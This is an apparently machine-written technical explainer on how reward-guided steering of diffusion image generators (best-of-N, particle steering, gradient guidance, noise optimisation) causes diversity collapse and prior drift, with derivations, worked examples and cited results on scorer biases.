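# Diversity collapse and prior drift in reward-guided diffusion sampling

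## How diffusion models sample images and how scorers steer them

Reward-guided diffusion sampling is a family of techniques for steering an image or video generator while it runs. The generator, a diffusion model, turns random noise into a picture over a few dozen small steps. A separate program, the scorer, gives finished or half-finished pictures a numerical score, which the sampling procedure uses to favour some outcomes over others. The generator's weights don't change. People use these techniques to get pictures that look better or follow the prompt more closely without retraining the generator.

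Steering has two common side effects. The first is diversity collapse, in which images generated from different random noise or different prompts are more alike than they would be without steering. The second is prior drift, in which the images as a group move away from the distribution the model learned. Both arise from how sampling works and what scorers measure.

### From noise to image

During training, an algorithm takes a picture x₀ and mixes it with random Gaussian noise ε:

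xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here t counts noise levels, and ᾱₜ is a preset number that falls from almost 1 (nearly all picture) to almost 0 (nearly all noise) as t rises. The network receives the mixture, the noise level and usually a text prompt, and learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the sampler draws pure noise and works back down through the levels. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, set out the standard step:

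1. The network predicts the noise ε̂ in the current state xₜ.
2. The sampler subtracts that noise and rescales, which gives a guess at the finished picture.
3. The sampler moves to a slightly cleaner state xₜ₋₁, a weighted mix of xₜ and the guess, and in many versions adds a little fresh noise.

The guess is the clean-image estimate, and much of the steering literature depends on it. Its formula is the mixing equation solved for x₀, with the predicted noise in place of the true noise:

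x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √ᾱₜ

In a well-trained network, this approximates E[x₀ | xₜ], the average of all the images that could have produced the current noisy state. Early in the run, many different images could have produced it, so their average is blurry. Dividing by √ᾱₜ also amplifies errors in the predicted noise at this stage. The formula multiplies these errors by about 10 when ᾱₜ is 0.01, but by only about a third when ᾱₜ is 0.9.

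*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows how much this matters for scoring. It reports scores for the clean-image estimates along a 40-step run, using one landscape prompt and several seeds. Up to step 15, every estimate scored low. Good candidates began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, and only after that could the candidates generally be told apart by score. The experiment covers one prompt and one scorer, but the estimates are blurry whichever scorer is used, so a method that rates images mid-run has little useful information for much of the run.

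Flow models are closely related to diffusion models, but they learn to predict a velocity instead of the noise. In the common straight-line version, the state is xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε, with t running from 0 to 1, and the clean-image estimate is xₜ minus t times the predicted velocity. Many diffusion and flow models work on a compressed version of the image, so the sampler must decode it before using a scorer that takes pixels as input.

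Randomness enters sampling through the initial noise and, in some samplers, through noise added along the way. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) write both kinds of sampler as differential equations in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*. The deterministic equation has no random term, so the same seed and prompt always give the same image. The stochastic equation doubles the pull towards more likely images and adds random noise that offsets the increase. Two runs from the same initial noise therefore give different images unless they also use the same added noise. With small enough steps, both samplers produce the same overall distribution of images.

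With the prompt and the weights fixed, noise is the only source of variety. A procedure therefore reduces variety if it discards most of the noise it draws or makes different noise lead to similar pictures.

Researchers usually measure the compute used in sampling by the number of function evaluations (NFE), meaning calls to the model. Ma and colleagues use 30 for an ordinary image from FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model, and 250 for one from a smaller model that generates images of ImageNet classes. Extra denoising steps stop helping after a few dozen, which is a large part of why researchers began to use additional compute for steering. NFE excludes the compute needed to run the scorer and calculate gradients, so it makes methods that do a lot of either look more efficient than they are.

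### What the scorers measure

A scorer takes an image, usually with its prompt, and returns one number. Most popular scorers build on CLIP, a network that maps images and text into a shared space where matching pairs lie close together.

CLIPScore is the most direct use of CLIP. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) introduced the score to grade captions, and others later used it to grade generated pictures. The score is 2.5 · max(cos, 0), where cos is the cosine similarity between the picture's vector and the text's. CLIP learned from 400 million image-caption pairs from the web, without human ratings of the pictures, so the score measures how well picture and text match.

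The LAION aesthetic predictor, by contrast, takes no prompt. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes it as a linear model on top of CLIP's image features, trained to predict how people rate an image from 1 to 10 when asked how much they like it. According to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026), about 60% of the training images are photographs from an English-language contest website, with a median of 201 ratings each. The rest are AI-generated pictures and a small set of logo images, with a median of one rating each.

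The predictor accordingly scores some genres of art higher than others. When Taylor and colleagues ran it on 81,444 artworks from the WikiArt collection, cityscapes, portraits and landscapes made up 39% of the collection but 73% of the works that scored 6.5 or more. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6. A sampler guided by this score can therefore raise it by shifting images toward the higher-scoring genres, whatever the prompt asks for. The base model may already be biased in that direction, because the first version of Stable Diffusion was trained on images that the same predictor had rated 5 or higher.

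ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 learned from people's choices between pictures for the same prompt. Training rewards the network for putting the chosen picture's score above the other's. The main difference is whose choices they were:

- ImageReward builds on BLIP, another image-text network. Xu and colleagues hired and trained annotators, who supplied 136,892 comparisons over 8,878 prompts from real users.
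- PickScore, according to *An Evaluation Framework for Product Images Background Inpainting based on Human Feedback* (2024), is a CLIP-based scorer that learned from users of a web application picking the better of two generated images. Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, count 584,747 choices by 6,394 users.
- HPSv2, also a CLIP derivative, has the largest set of comparisons of the three, 798,090, but they come from only 57 employed annotators.

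Vision-language models, the general-purpose chatbots that accept pictures, can also judge pictures from instructions alone, without special training on preferences. Ma and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rate each picture from 0 to 100 on five criteria, such as accuracy to the prompt and visual quality, and averaged the results. Liu and colleagues warn that such judges can favour a picture because of its position in a comparison, and that their ratings can be no better than the underlying model.

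Liu and colleagues gathered accuracies from several papers for how well the dedicated scorers predict what people choose. Each figure below is the percentage of pairs in which the scorer gave the higher score to the image people preferred. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Scorer | ImageReward's data | HPSv2's data | PickScore's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 54.3 | 71.2 | 60.8 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 57.4 | 72.6 | 56.8 |
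| ImageReward | 65.1 | 70.6 | 61.1 |
| PickScore | 62.9 | 79.8 | 70.5 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 83.3 | 67.4 |

PickScore and HPSv2 each beat the other four scorers on their own data. ImageReward narrowly fails to do so on its own data, and on HPSv2's data it does slightly worse than plain CLIP, which was not trained on preferences. Some of the shortfall arises because people disagree about which image is better. In tests by Xu and colleagues, two annotators agreed on 65.3% of pairs, and ImageReward agreed with an annotator just as often.

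Four of these five scorers derive from CLIP, so when one of them steers and another acts as the held-out scorer, the second is only partly independent. Liu and colleagues raise the related problem of circularity, where grading a system with the scorer it optimised, or a very similar one, can inflate the result. The accuracies also come from fixed collections of pictures that nobody had optimised for a high score, so they don't show how a scorer behaves when a search tries to maximise its score.

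### Four ways to steer

Best-of-N, the simplest method, generates N images independently and keeps the one with the highest score. It needs N complete trajectories and works with any scorer because it uses only the final score. Ma and colleagues ran it with 2,880 calls to FLUX.1-dev per prompt, enough for 96 candidates.

Particle steering intervenes earlier, while the pictures are only partly denoised. It runs several of them, called particles, side by side. At intervals it scores them, typically through their clean-image estimates, then copies the promising ones and drops the rest. This method also works with any scorer. In *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) got gains with as few as two to four particles. The sampler must add noise along the way, or the copies would finish as identical pictures.

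Gradient guidance can work with a single trajectory. At each denoising step, it computes how small changes to the current state would change the score, then nudges the state in the direction that raises the score. This requires a differentiable scorer with accessible gradients, such as the neural scorers in the table. A chatbot available only through a web service can't be used this way because its gradients aren't accessible.

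Initial-noise optimisation changes the noise that sampling starts from and leaves the denoising steps unchanged. It generates a picture, scores it, traces the gradient back through the whole run to the noise, adjusts the noise and repeats. The usual form needs a differentiable scorer, though Ma and colleagues also test a version that tries nearby noises and moves to the best one. Refining a single trajectory this way takes a lot of compute. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) runs 50 rounds of 100 sampling steps for each picture, and also extends the method to the noise injected at later steps.

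None of the four changes the model's weights, so a user can switch scorers from one image to the next. They do change the distribution of outputs, by design. Uehara and colleagues treat the methods in their tutorial as different ways to approximate the reward-tilted distribution, which is the base model's distribution reweighted towards high scores.

### Reward hacking and the single-image score

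*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking in image generation as a rise in scores while people judge the pictures to be worse. For example, Zhai and colleagues asked for an image of a fly and used an existing method to optimise the noise for the LAION aesthetic score. The score rose, but the picture no longer showed a fly. The aesthetic predictor never receives the prompt, so it did not penalise the fly's absence. Zhai and colleagues attribute the general problem to scorers being trained on ordinary pictures, while optimisation produces pictures that the base model would rarely make and that the scorers can't rate reliably. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) points more specifically to scorers' oversensitivity to fine high-frequency patterns. Reward hacking also occurs in training. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement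 Learning* (2026) reports unrealistic artifacts with high scores across every type of scorer it tried, which suggests that the scorers are responsible for much of the problem.

Diversity collapse can happen without any of this. Suppose someone asks for a dog a hundred times and gets a hundred nearly identical golden retrievers at sunset, each scoring 6.5. A hundred different dogs with scores between 5.5 and 6.5 will have a lower average, so the retrievers rank higher. Each retriever picture may be good enough to deserve its 6.5. But the scorer rates one picture at a time, and the total is the sum of those ratings, so it doesn't measure how similar the pictures are to each other. Even "originality", one of the five criteria in Gemini's instructions, can only mean the originality of a single picture.

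Ma and colleagues saw the effect when they used image classifiers as scorers on ImageNet. The classifiers rated each image separately, and the variety of the results fell sharply as the search budget grew. They call this "verifier hacking". In the same setting, they also tried FID as the scorer. FID measures the distance between two sets of images, so they chose each image for its effect on the statistics of the whole set. FID then kept improving as the search grew. This required precomputed statistics of the real ImageNet images, and someone typing a new prompt has no such reference set.

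## What diversity collapse and prior drift mean

Both terms describe a change from one distribution to another. For a given prompt, let p(x) be the base model's probability of producing image x, and q(x) the steered sampler's probability of producing it. Prior drift is any difference between q and p. The KL divergence gives its size:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · ln(q(x) / p(x))

The sum runs over all possible images. It is zero when q and p are identical, and large when q often produces images that p rarely does.

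Diversity collapse means that samples from q are less varied than samples from p. A simple way to measure variety is to sort the images into kinds, such as compositions, and calculate the entropy H = −Σ qₖ · ln qₖ, where qₖ is the share of kind k. The exponential of H is the effective number of kinds, which is 4 if four kinds are equally common and 1 if every image is of the same kind.

A steered model's variety has to be compared with the base model's on the same prompt, because variety differs a lot between prompts and models even without a scorer. *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (2025) compared long prompts with versions cut to their first sentence or first three sentences, using six seeds for each. The long prompts gave less varied images in every model, since each added detail rules out some pictures. *Manifold-Constrained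 Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (2026) reports that distilled models, which learn to generate an image in a few denoising steps, can also give very similar images for different seeds without steering.

If variety across seeds falls, q must differ from p, so this kind of collapse always involves drift, though drift can occur without collapse. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a distance that compares how spread out two sets of images are and ignores any shift of the whole set. Under this distance, a model can take on a new style without a penalty as long as its images stay as varied as before. The paper studies fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights to raise the score. Much of the theory comes from fine-tuning, and it carries over to steering when both aim at the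 same target distribution.

### The reward-tilted distribution

Some drift is the purpose of steering, so it helps to know how much drift a given goal requires. If the only goal is the highest average score, the best q produces nothing but the top-scoring image. The standard remedy, as *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) explains, is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. The goal is then to choose the q that maximises

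E_q[r(x)] − (1/λ) · KL(q‖p)

where r(x) is the score and E_q is the average over images drawn from q. The solution is the reward-tilted distribution:

p_λ(x) = p(x) · exp(λ · r(x)) / Z

Z is the sum of p(x) · exp(λ · r(x)) over all images, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The derivation takes three steps:

1. Multiply the goal by λ, which doesn't change which q is best, and write out the KL term. This gives Σ q · λr − Σ q · ln(q/p).
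2. Since λr is the logarithm of exp(λr), the two sums combine into −Σ q · ln(q / (p · exp(λr))).
3. Replace p · exp(λr) with Z · p_λ. The result is ln Z − KL(q‖p_λ).

The term ln Z doesn't depend on q. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals p_λ, so p_λ is the single best choice. The last line also shows that any other q falls short of the best possible value by KL(q‖p_λ)/λ. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) uses this to recast score maximisation as matching a target.

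A tilt is also the distribution closest to the base model in KL among all those whose average score is at least some target, as *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper's particle-steering method, TRAILMIX, estimates the smallest λ that reaches the target for each prompt. If the base model already reaches it, λ is zero and the base distribution is unchanged.

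GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out what the formula implies for any two images a and b:

p_λ(a) / p_λ(b) = (p(a) / p(b)) · exp(λ · (r(a) − r(b)))

The tilt leaves the ratio between the two images' probabilities unchanged if their scores are equal, but even a modest difference in score can change it greatly. Singhal and colleagues steered with ImageReward at λ = 10 and reported that its scores fall between −2 and 2. At that setting, a half-point lead multiplies an image's relative probability by e⁵, or about 148. The same λ would have a quite different effect with a scorer that uses another scale.

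### An example with four compositions

Suppose a model produces four compositions for a prompt, which make up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of its images. The scorer gives them 0, 1, 2 and 3 points, so the most common composition has the lowest score. Tilting at λ = 1 first multiplies each share by exp(score), which gives 0.40, 0.82, 1.48 and 2.01. Dividing these by their sum, Z = 4.70, then gives the new shares.

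| λ | Share scoring 0 | Share scoring 1 | Share scoring 2 | Share scoring 3 | Average score | KL (nats) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 1.55 | 0.14 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 2.08 | 0.54 | 3.5 |
| 3 | under 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 2.90 | 1.89 | 1.4 |

At λ = 0.5, variety goes up because the base model favours the low-scoring compositions, so a mild tilt evens out the shares. At λ = 1, the composition that was most common has become the rarest and the average score has doubled, yet the effective number has hardly changed. The outputs have drifted with almost no collapse, and a measure of variety alone would not detect this drift. At λ = 3, the outputs have both drifted and collapsed.

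As λ grows further, the fourth composition's share approaches 100% and the effective number approaches 1. The KL divergence levels off at ln(1/0.10), or about 2.3 nats, because the base model made that composition a tenth of the time. This limit is higher when the best images are rarer under the base model.

Many different images can still share one composition. If the scorer rates each image separately and one image has the highest score, the limit of collapse is that single image. Jena and colleagues prove this for pure score maximisation and conclude that reward hacking is inevitable, however good the scorer. But they count the loss of variety itself as reward hacking, and their proof doesn't show that the remaining image is a bad one.

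The proof also assumes a single best image, a condition that *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) states explicitly. Dymetman works out what happens with ties, using a scorer that only passes or fails outputs. In a toy example, three outputs with base probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18 pass, and two others fail. As λ grows, the probabilities of the failing outputs approach zero, and those of the passing outputs approach 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, in the same ratio as before. Complete collapse therefore results from scorers that rank every image without ties, as neural scorers with continuous outputs practically always do.

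### Intended and algorithmic narrowing

The change from p to p_λ is intended, in the sense that it follows from the chosen scorer and λ. Any difference between p_λ and the sampler's actual output q comes from the algorithm. Suppose a crude sampler for the four compositions replaces 54% of the base model's images with the fourth composition and leaves the rest unchanged. Its average score is 2.08, the same as for the tilt at λ = 1, but it drifts further from the base model (a KL divergence of 0.72 nats instead of 0.54) and its output is less diverse (an effective number of about 3 instead of 3.5).

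The same thing happens in real samplers. Singhal and colleagues compared rules for deciding which particles to copy. These rules all converge to the same tilted distribution as the number of particles grows, but with the same λ and the same small number of particles, a rule based on each particle's best score so far could produce less varied images than one based on its latest improvement.

*Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) calculates the excess exactly for a simple form of gradient guidance. The base distribution is a bell curve with variance σ², and the score falls with the squared distance from a target point. When λσ² = 1, the exact tilt keeps a third of the variance, while guidance based on a single predicted outcome per step keeps 13.5%. The scorer is correct in this case, so the algorithm causes all of the excess.

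A strong tilt can also favor a less diverse candidate when a procedure can't reach p_λ exactly. Dymetman compares two imperfect candidates in the toy example. One passes 93% of the time and keeps the three valid outputs in their original proportions, while the other passes 98% of the time but gives one output 88% of the total. When λ exceeds about 16, the narrow candidate ranks higher because its slightly higher pass rate outweighs its greater distance from the base model.

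Narrowing can be undesirable even when it is intended. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) show an oily, over-rendered picture made for a prompt that asked for minimalism. People rated it low, but the scorer, a version of HPSv2, rated it high. A perfect sampler for the tilted distribution would produce more such pictures. Fine-tuning experiments in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) also support this. A KL penalty slowed the rise in score, but runs with and without it showed similar reward hacking once they had reached similar scores.

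That evidence points to the scorer as the cause, whereas Dandapanthula and Boffi attribute the problem to the approximation. In one of their tests, the scorer rewarded brightness inside a circle at the top right of the picture. Ordinary guidance removed the welder the prompt asked for, but a corrected version reached a high score with the welder still there. The two explanations are compatible. A better algorithm can prevent that kind of damage, but when p_λ itself favours glossy pictures, the remedy is a better scorer or a smaller λ.

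### Seeds, prompts and batches

Variety can fall in different places. Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Vendi Score*, separate two of them with an identity from information theory, where X is the image and T is the prompt:

H(X) = H(X|T) + I(X;T)

H(X|T) is the variety that remains once the prompt is known, which comes from the seeds. I(X;T), the mutual information, measures how much the image depends on the prompt. Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product. If each of two equally common prompts gives four equally common images, and the two sets don't overlap, the effective number of images overall is 4 × 2 = 8. If each prompt gives only one image, different from the other prompt's, it is 1 × 2 = 2. If both prompts give the same four images, it is 4 × 1 = 4. Jalali and colleagues calculate these quantities from similarities between images and between prompts, so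 the images don't have to be sorted by hand.

Narrowing across seeds becomes noticeable when someone runs one prompt several times. Jena and colleagues used the same six seeds to generate images of an astronaut on a rainbow unicorn with SDXL, a text-to-image model, before and after fine-tuning it on PickScore. The tuned model's images lost the variation in pose and background. Liu, Li and colleagues also report repeated subjects and scene layouts after tuning on PickScore.

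Convergence across prompts is harder to notice, because it doesn't show in the images from any single prompt. Chen and colleagues call it "preference mode collapse". They found that tuned models produced similar faces, styles, layouts and lighting even when prompts asked for different ones. Their benchmark has 3,200 prompts that each name such an attribute, so a model that follows instructions has to vary its output. Images can converge in style while remaining varied in subject, so counting compositions wouldn't be enough to detect the collapse.

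Images within a batch can be duplicates even when the individual images show no drift. For example, a sampler could draw one image from the base model and return four copies of it. Over many batches, each composition would appear as often as it does in the base model's output, so an analyst who checked only one image from each batch would miss the duplication.

Particle steering risks a milder version of this. Gourabathina and colleagues note that copied particles share an intermediate state and may finish as similar images. But the loss of diversity can be small. In a text generation test, *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) reports a diversity score based on distinct word pairs of 0.70 to 0.71 for particle methods, compared with 0.74 for best-of-N.

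### Reweighting and leaving the model's range

In the four-composition example, steering only changes how often the model's usual images appear. Each image could have come from the base model, so the change is visible only across many images. Steering can also produce images that the base model would almost never make, in which case a single image may be enough to reveal the problem.

An exact tilt can't produce an image that the base model can't, because where p(x) is zero, p_λ(x) is zero too, whatever the score. If q produces such an image, KL(q‖p) is infinite, so *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) restricts the formula for the distance to the tilt to distributions that stay within the base model's support. But a sampler that adds Gaussian noise gives almost any arrangement of pixels some tiny probability, so in practice the useful distinction is between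 images that might turn up in a realistic number of attempts and images that wouldn't.

A large λ can push even the exact tilt across that boundary. Suppose that one in a billion of the base model's images contains a pattern that raises the score by 2 points, and that all the others score the same. At λ = 10, the tilt multiplies the pattern's relative weight by e²⁰, or about 485 million. The pattern then appears in about a third of the images, at a KL divergence of about 6 nats. Best-of-N with a hundred candidates would almost certainly not return such an image, because it can only choose among images drawn from the base model.

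Gradient methods lack this protection because they can build the pattern step by step. *Spectral Evolution Search* uses the term "out-of-distribution reward hacking" for searches that end on high-scoring images far from anything common in the training data.

### Hard cases

For some prompts, the user wants large drift and less variety. GenEval, a benchmark of simple prompts, uses an object detector to check whether objects are in the right positions relative to each other. In tests by Gourabathina and colleagues, single images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL passed this check only 5% and 6% of the time. For a prompt with a 5% success rate, keeping only the successes means a KL divergence of ln(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats, which is more than the four-composition example can reach at any λ. With four particles and ImageReward as the scorer, TRAILMIX raised the pass rates to 8% and 17%, far below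 the 100% that keeping only successes would give.

Removing failures also tends to lower measured diversity, because there are many ways to get a prompt wrong. *GRADE* (2024) found that the more often a model's images failed to match the prompt, the more diverse the model appeared, with a correlation of 0.8 across models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) addresses this in language models by measuring diversity both over all answers and over only the correct ones. On an instruction-following test, 83% of the lost diversity was also missing among the correct answers. On a coding test, the figure was 38%, and the rest came from having fewer wrong answers. The same check would work for images, by comparing the diversity of the base model's successes with that of the steered sampler's. At a 5% success rate, getting ten successes would require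 about 200 base images.

The opposite case is a set of varied but unrealistic images, such as a different pattern of artifacts for every seed. The effective number may match or exceed the base model's, so there is no collapse, but the drift is severe because the base model rarely makes any of these images. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists visual degradation and lost diversity as separate symptoms. Checking the realism of single images can detect this failure, which variety measures miss, but it can't detect a hundred excellent pictures of the same dog.

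A scorer may also rate quality correctly, regardless of composition. An exact tilt multiplies each composition's share by a factor proportional to the average of exp(λr) over its images. If quality varies in the same way within every composition, this factor is the same for all of them, and their shares don't change at any finite λ. If the base model draws one composition better than the rest, the shares do change, and that much narrowing is intended. But if quality varies in the same way within every composition and the steered images still cluster on one, the cause is the sampling procedure.

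## How best-of-N selection narrows the images

Best-of-N leaves the sampling process alone, so the narrowing comes entirely from the images it discards. That makes the effect unusually easy to calculate.

### The distribution of the winning image

Let F(s) be the share of the base model's images that score s or less. An image x wins if one candidate is x and the other N − 1 all score lower. A given candidate is x with probability density p(x), and the others all score lower with probability F(r(x))^(N−1). Any of the N candidates can be the winner, so the density of the selected image is

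q(x) = N · F(r(x))^(N−1) · p(x)

The factor in front of p(x) depends only on how the image ranks among the base model's images, and it can't exceed N. With N = 64, an image that outscores 99% of them becomes about 34 times as likely as under the base model (64 · 0.99⁶³). An image of median score is practically never selected.

The KL divergence from the base model is the average of ln(q/p) over selected images, which is ln N + (N − 1) · E[ln F(r(x))]. If the scores have no ties, F(r(x)) is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for ordinary images. For the winner it is the largest of N such numbers, and the average logarithm of that largest number is −1/N. Hence

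KL(q‖p) = ln N − (N − 1)/N

This gives a drift of 0.64 nats at N = 4, 3.17 at N = 64 and 4.55 at N = 256. The amount doesn't depend on the scorer or the base model. For a given N, selecting for beauty, match with the prompt or the amount of green causes exactly the same amount of drift, and the scorer determines only its direction.

This formula is in general only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Language-model researchers had long treated it as exact. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. The true KL divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula overestimates the divergence when the same output can appear more than once among the candidates, and the error is at most 2N(N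 − 1) times the probability of the most likely output.

Image generators start from continuous noise and almost never produce the same picture twice, so the formula should be close to exact for them. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the bound to continuous outputs. Part of its condition for equality is that the scorer never gives two outputs the same score, but the derivation above requires only that ties among the candidates have zero probability.

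Mroueh also bounds the total variation distance, the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The bound is 47% at N = 4 and 92% at N = 64. The gain in score levels off much sooner than the drift. Beirami and colleagues show that the winner outscores a fresh image from the base model at most N/(N + 1) of the time. Going from 64 candidates to 256 raises that limit only from 98.5% to 99.6% but adds 1.4 nats of drift.

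### Selection among four compositions

The four compositions in the earlier example have base shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% and scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Best-of-N selects the rarest composition whenever at least one candidate has it, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9^N. This probability is 34% at N = 4, 81% at N = 16 and 99.9% at N = 64.

| N | Share scoring 0 | Share scoring 1 | Share scoring 2 | Share scoring 3 | Average score | KL between compositions (nats) | Effective number | ln N − (N − 1)/N |
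|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base model) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 2.08 | 0.59 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| 16 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 2.81 | 1.68 | 1.6 | 1.84 |
| 64 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | over 0.99 | 3.00 | 2.29 | 1.0 | 3.17 |

Best-of-4 reaches almost exactly the same average score as the tilt at λ = 1, but it drifts slightly further (0.59 nats instead of 0.54) and leaves slightly less variety (an effective number of 3.2 instead of 3.5). The extra drift is unavoidable because the tilt reaches a given average with the least possible drift.

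The last column shows the total drift when images within a composition also differ slightly in score. At N = 64, the total exceeds the drift between compositions by 0.88 nats. The composition is settled by then, but selection keeps narrowing other features that affect the score, such as pose, lighting or palette.

Best-of-N also ignores the size of score differences. Suppose the compositions scored 5.00, 5.01, 5.02 and 5.03. A tilt at λ = 1 would barely change their shares, but best-of-64 would still return the one scored 5.03 99.9% of the time. A user who picks one N for all prompts therefore gets the full narrowing even on prompts where the score differences aren't meaningful.

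Real scores overlap between compositions, so the rare, high-scoring composition comes to dominate more slowly as N grows. Suppose the scores within every composition follow a bell curve of the same width, and the rare composition's curve sits one standard deviation above a curve that the other three share. Numerical integration shows that the rare composition then wins 20% of the time at N = 4, 34% at N = 16 and 48% at N = 64. Without overlap, it took only four candidates to reach about 34%.

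The total drift doesn't shrink, though. A neural scorer normally gives the same image the same score every time, so its error on each image is fixed, and selection favours images it overrates. This removes little visible variety if the errors are unrelated to visible features, but if they follow a pattern, such as overrating saturated colour, selection narrows the images towards that pattern.

### One taste for every prompt

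The same arithmetic applies across prompts. Suppose that 10% of the images for every prompt have a glossy, warmly lit look, and that the scorer always ranks images with this look highest. Without selection, the images for two different prompts both have the look 1% of the time. Best-of-16 selection raises this to 66%.

Very few studies have directly measured this convergence under best-of-N. Most of the evidence is about the scorers themselves or other ways of optimising against them.

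Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested whether scorers favour images that match a request for an unconventional look. They took 300 captions of ordinary scenes and had a language model rewrite them to ask for qualities that people usually avoid, such as bad lighting, clashing colours or a bleak mood. They generated one image from each version and checked which one each scorer rated higher for the rewritten prompt. A large vision-language model supplied the correct answers. HPSv3, a successor to HPSv2, rated the fitting image higher only 38.1% of the time, which is below chance. The figure was 56.5% for HPSv2.1, 76.2% for ImageReward and 85.1% for PickScore. CLIP, which had no training on preferences, scored 91.3%, so the requests weren't too hard to interpret.

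Those pairs came from different prompts, whereas best-of-N compares candidates for the same prompt, which are usually more alike. The bias can do harm only when some candidates match the request and others revert to the conventional look. Guo and colleagues found that tuned models often fail to follow such requests, so mixed pools are probably common.

*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) edited 40 facial attributes one at a time and measured how the scores changed. Of the 40, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score for PickScore, HPSv2.1, HPSv3 and MPS, another preference scorer. It ranked fourth for ImageReward.

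They also scored unedited pictures from five generators, which are closer to what best-of-N selects from. For these pictures, the correlation between HPSv3's score and predicted attractiveness ranged from 0.09 for FLUX.2 to 0.35 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 16 candidates scores on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Selecting it would then raise predicted attractiveness by about 0.6 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.35, and by less than 0.2 at 0.09. This estimate is rough because the correlations pool many prompts, and the correlation within one prompt may differ. It suggests that best-of-N consistently favors more attractive faces, by an amount that varies a lot with the generator.

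*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that optimising the initial noise for HPS or ImageReward, a stronger method than best-of-N, turned varied subjects into White ones. Best-of-N can't push a single image that far, but it selects for the same scores.

The look that wins depends on the scorer. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), which trained models to fill in missing parts of images, found that PickScore favoured dim lighting, simple compositions and muted colours. Training one of the models on HPSv2 instead gave very bright, busy and vivid pictures. Users who all select with the same scorer would thus tend towards the same look.

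### Selecting among 96 candidates

Ma and colleagues ran the most detailed test of best-of-N on a large text-to-image model. They used FLUX.1-dev and kept one image for each of the 200 prompts in DrawBench, which cover 11 categories. Each search used 2,880 calls on 96 candidates, so the formula gives 3.57 nats of drift for every scorer. The last column shows Gemini's average grade.

| Scorer used to select | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini grader |
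|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| All three, by rank | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Selecting on aesthetics lowered CLIPScore, and selecting on CLIPScore lowered the aesthetic score, but only by 2% to 3%. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the scorers' opposite biases. The aesthetic predictor often favours highly stylised pictures that depart from the prompt, while CLIP favours a match with the text over visual quality. Gemini's grade rose in both cases. By these measures, selecting from 96 candidates does not seriously degrade the average image.

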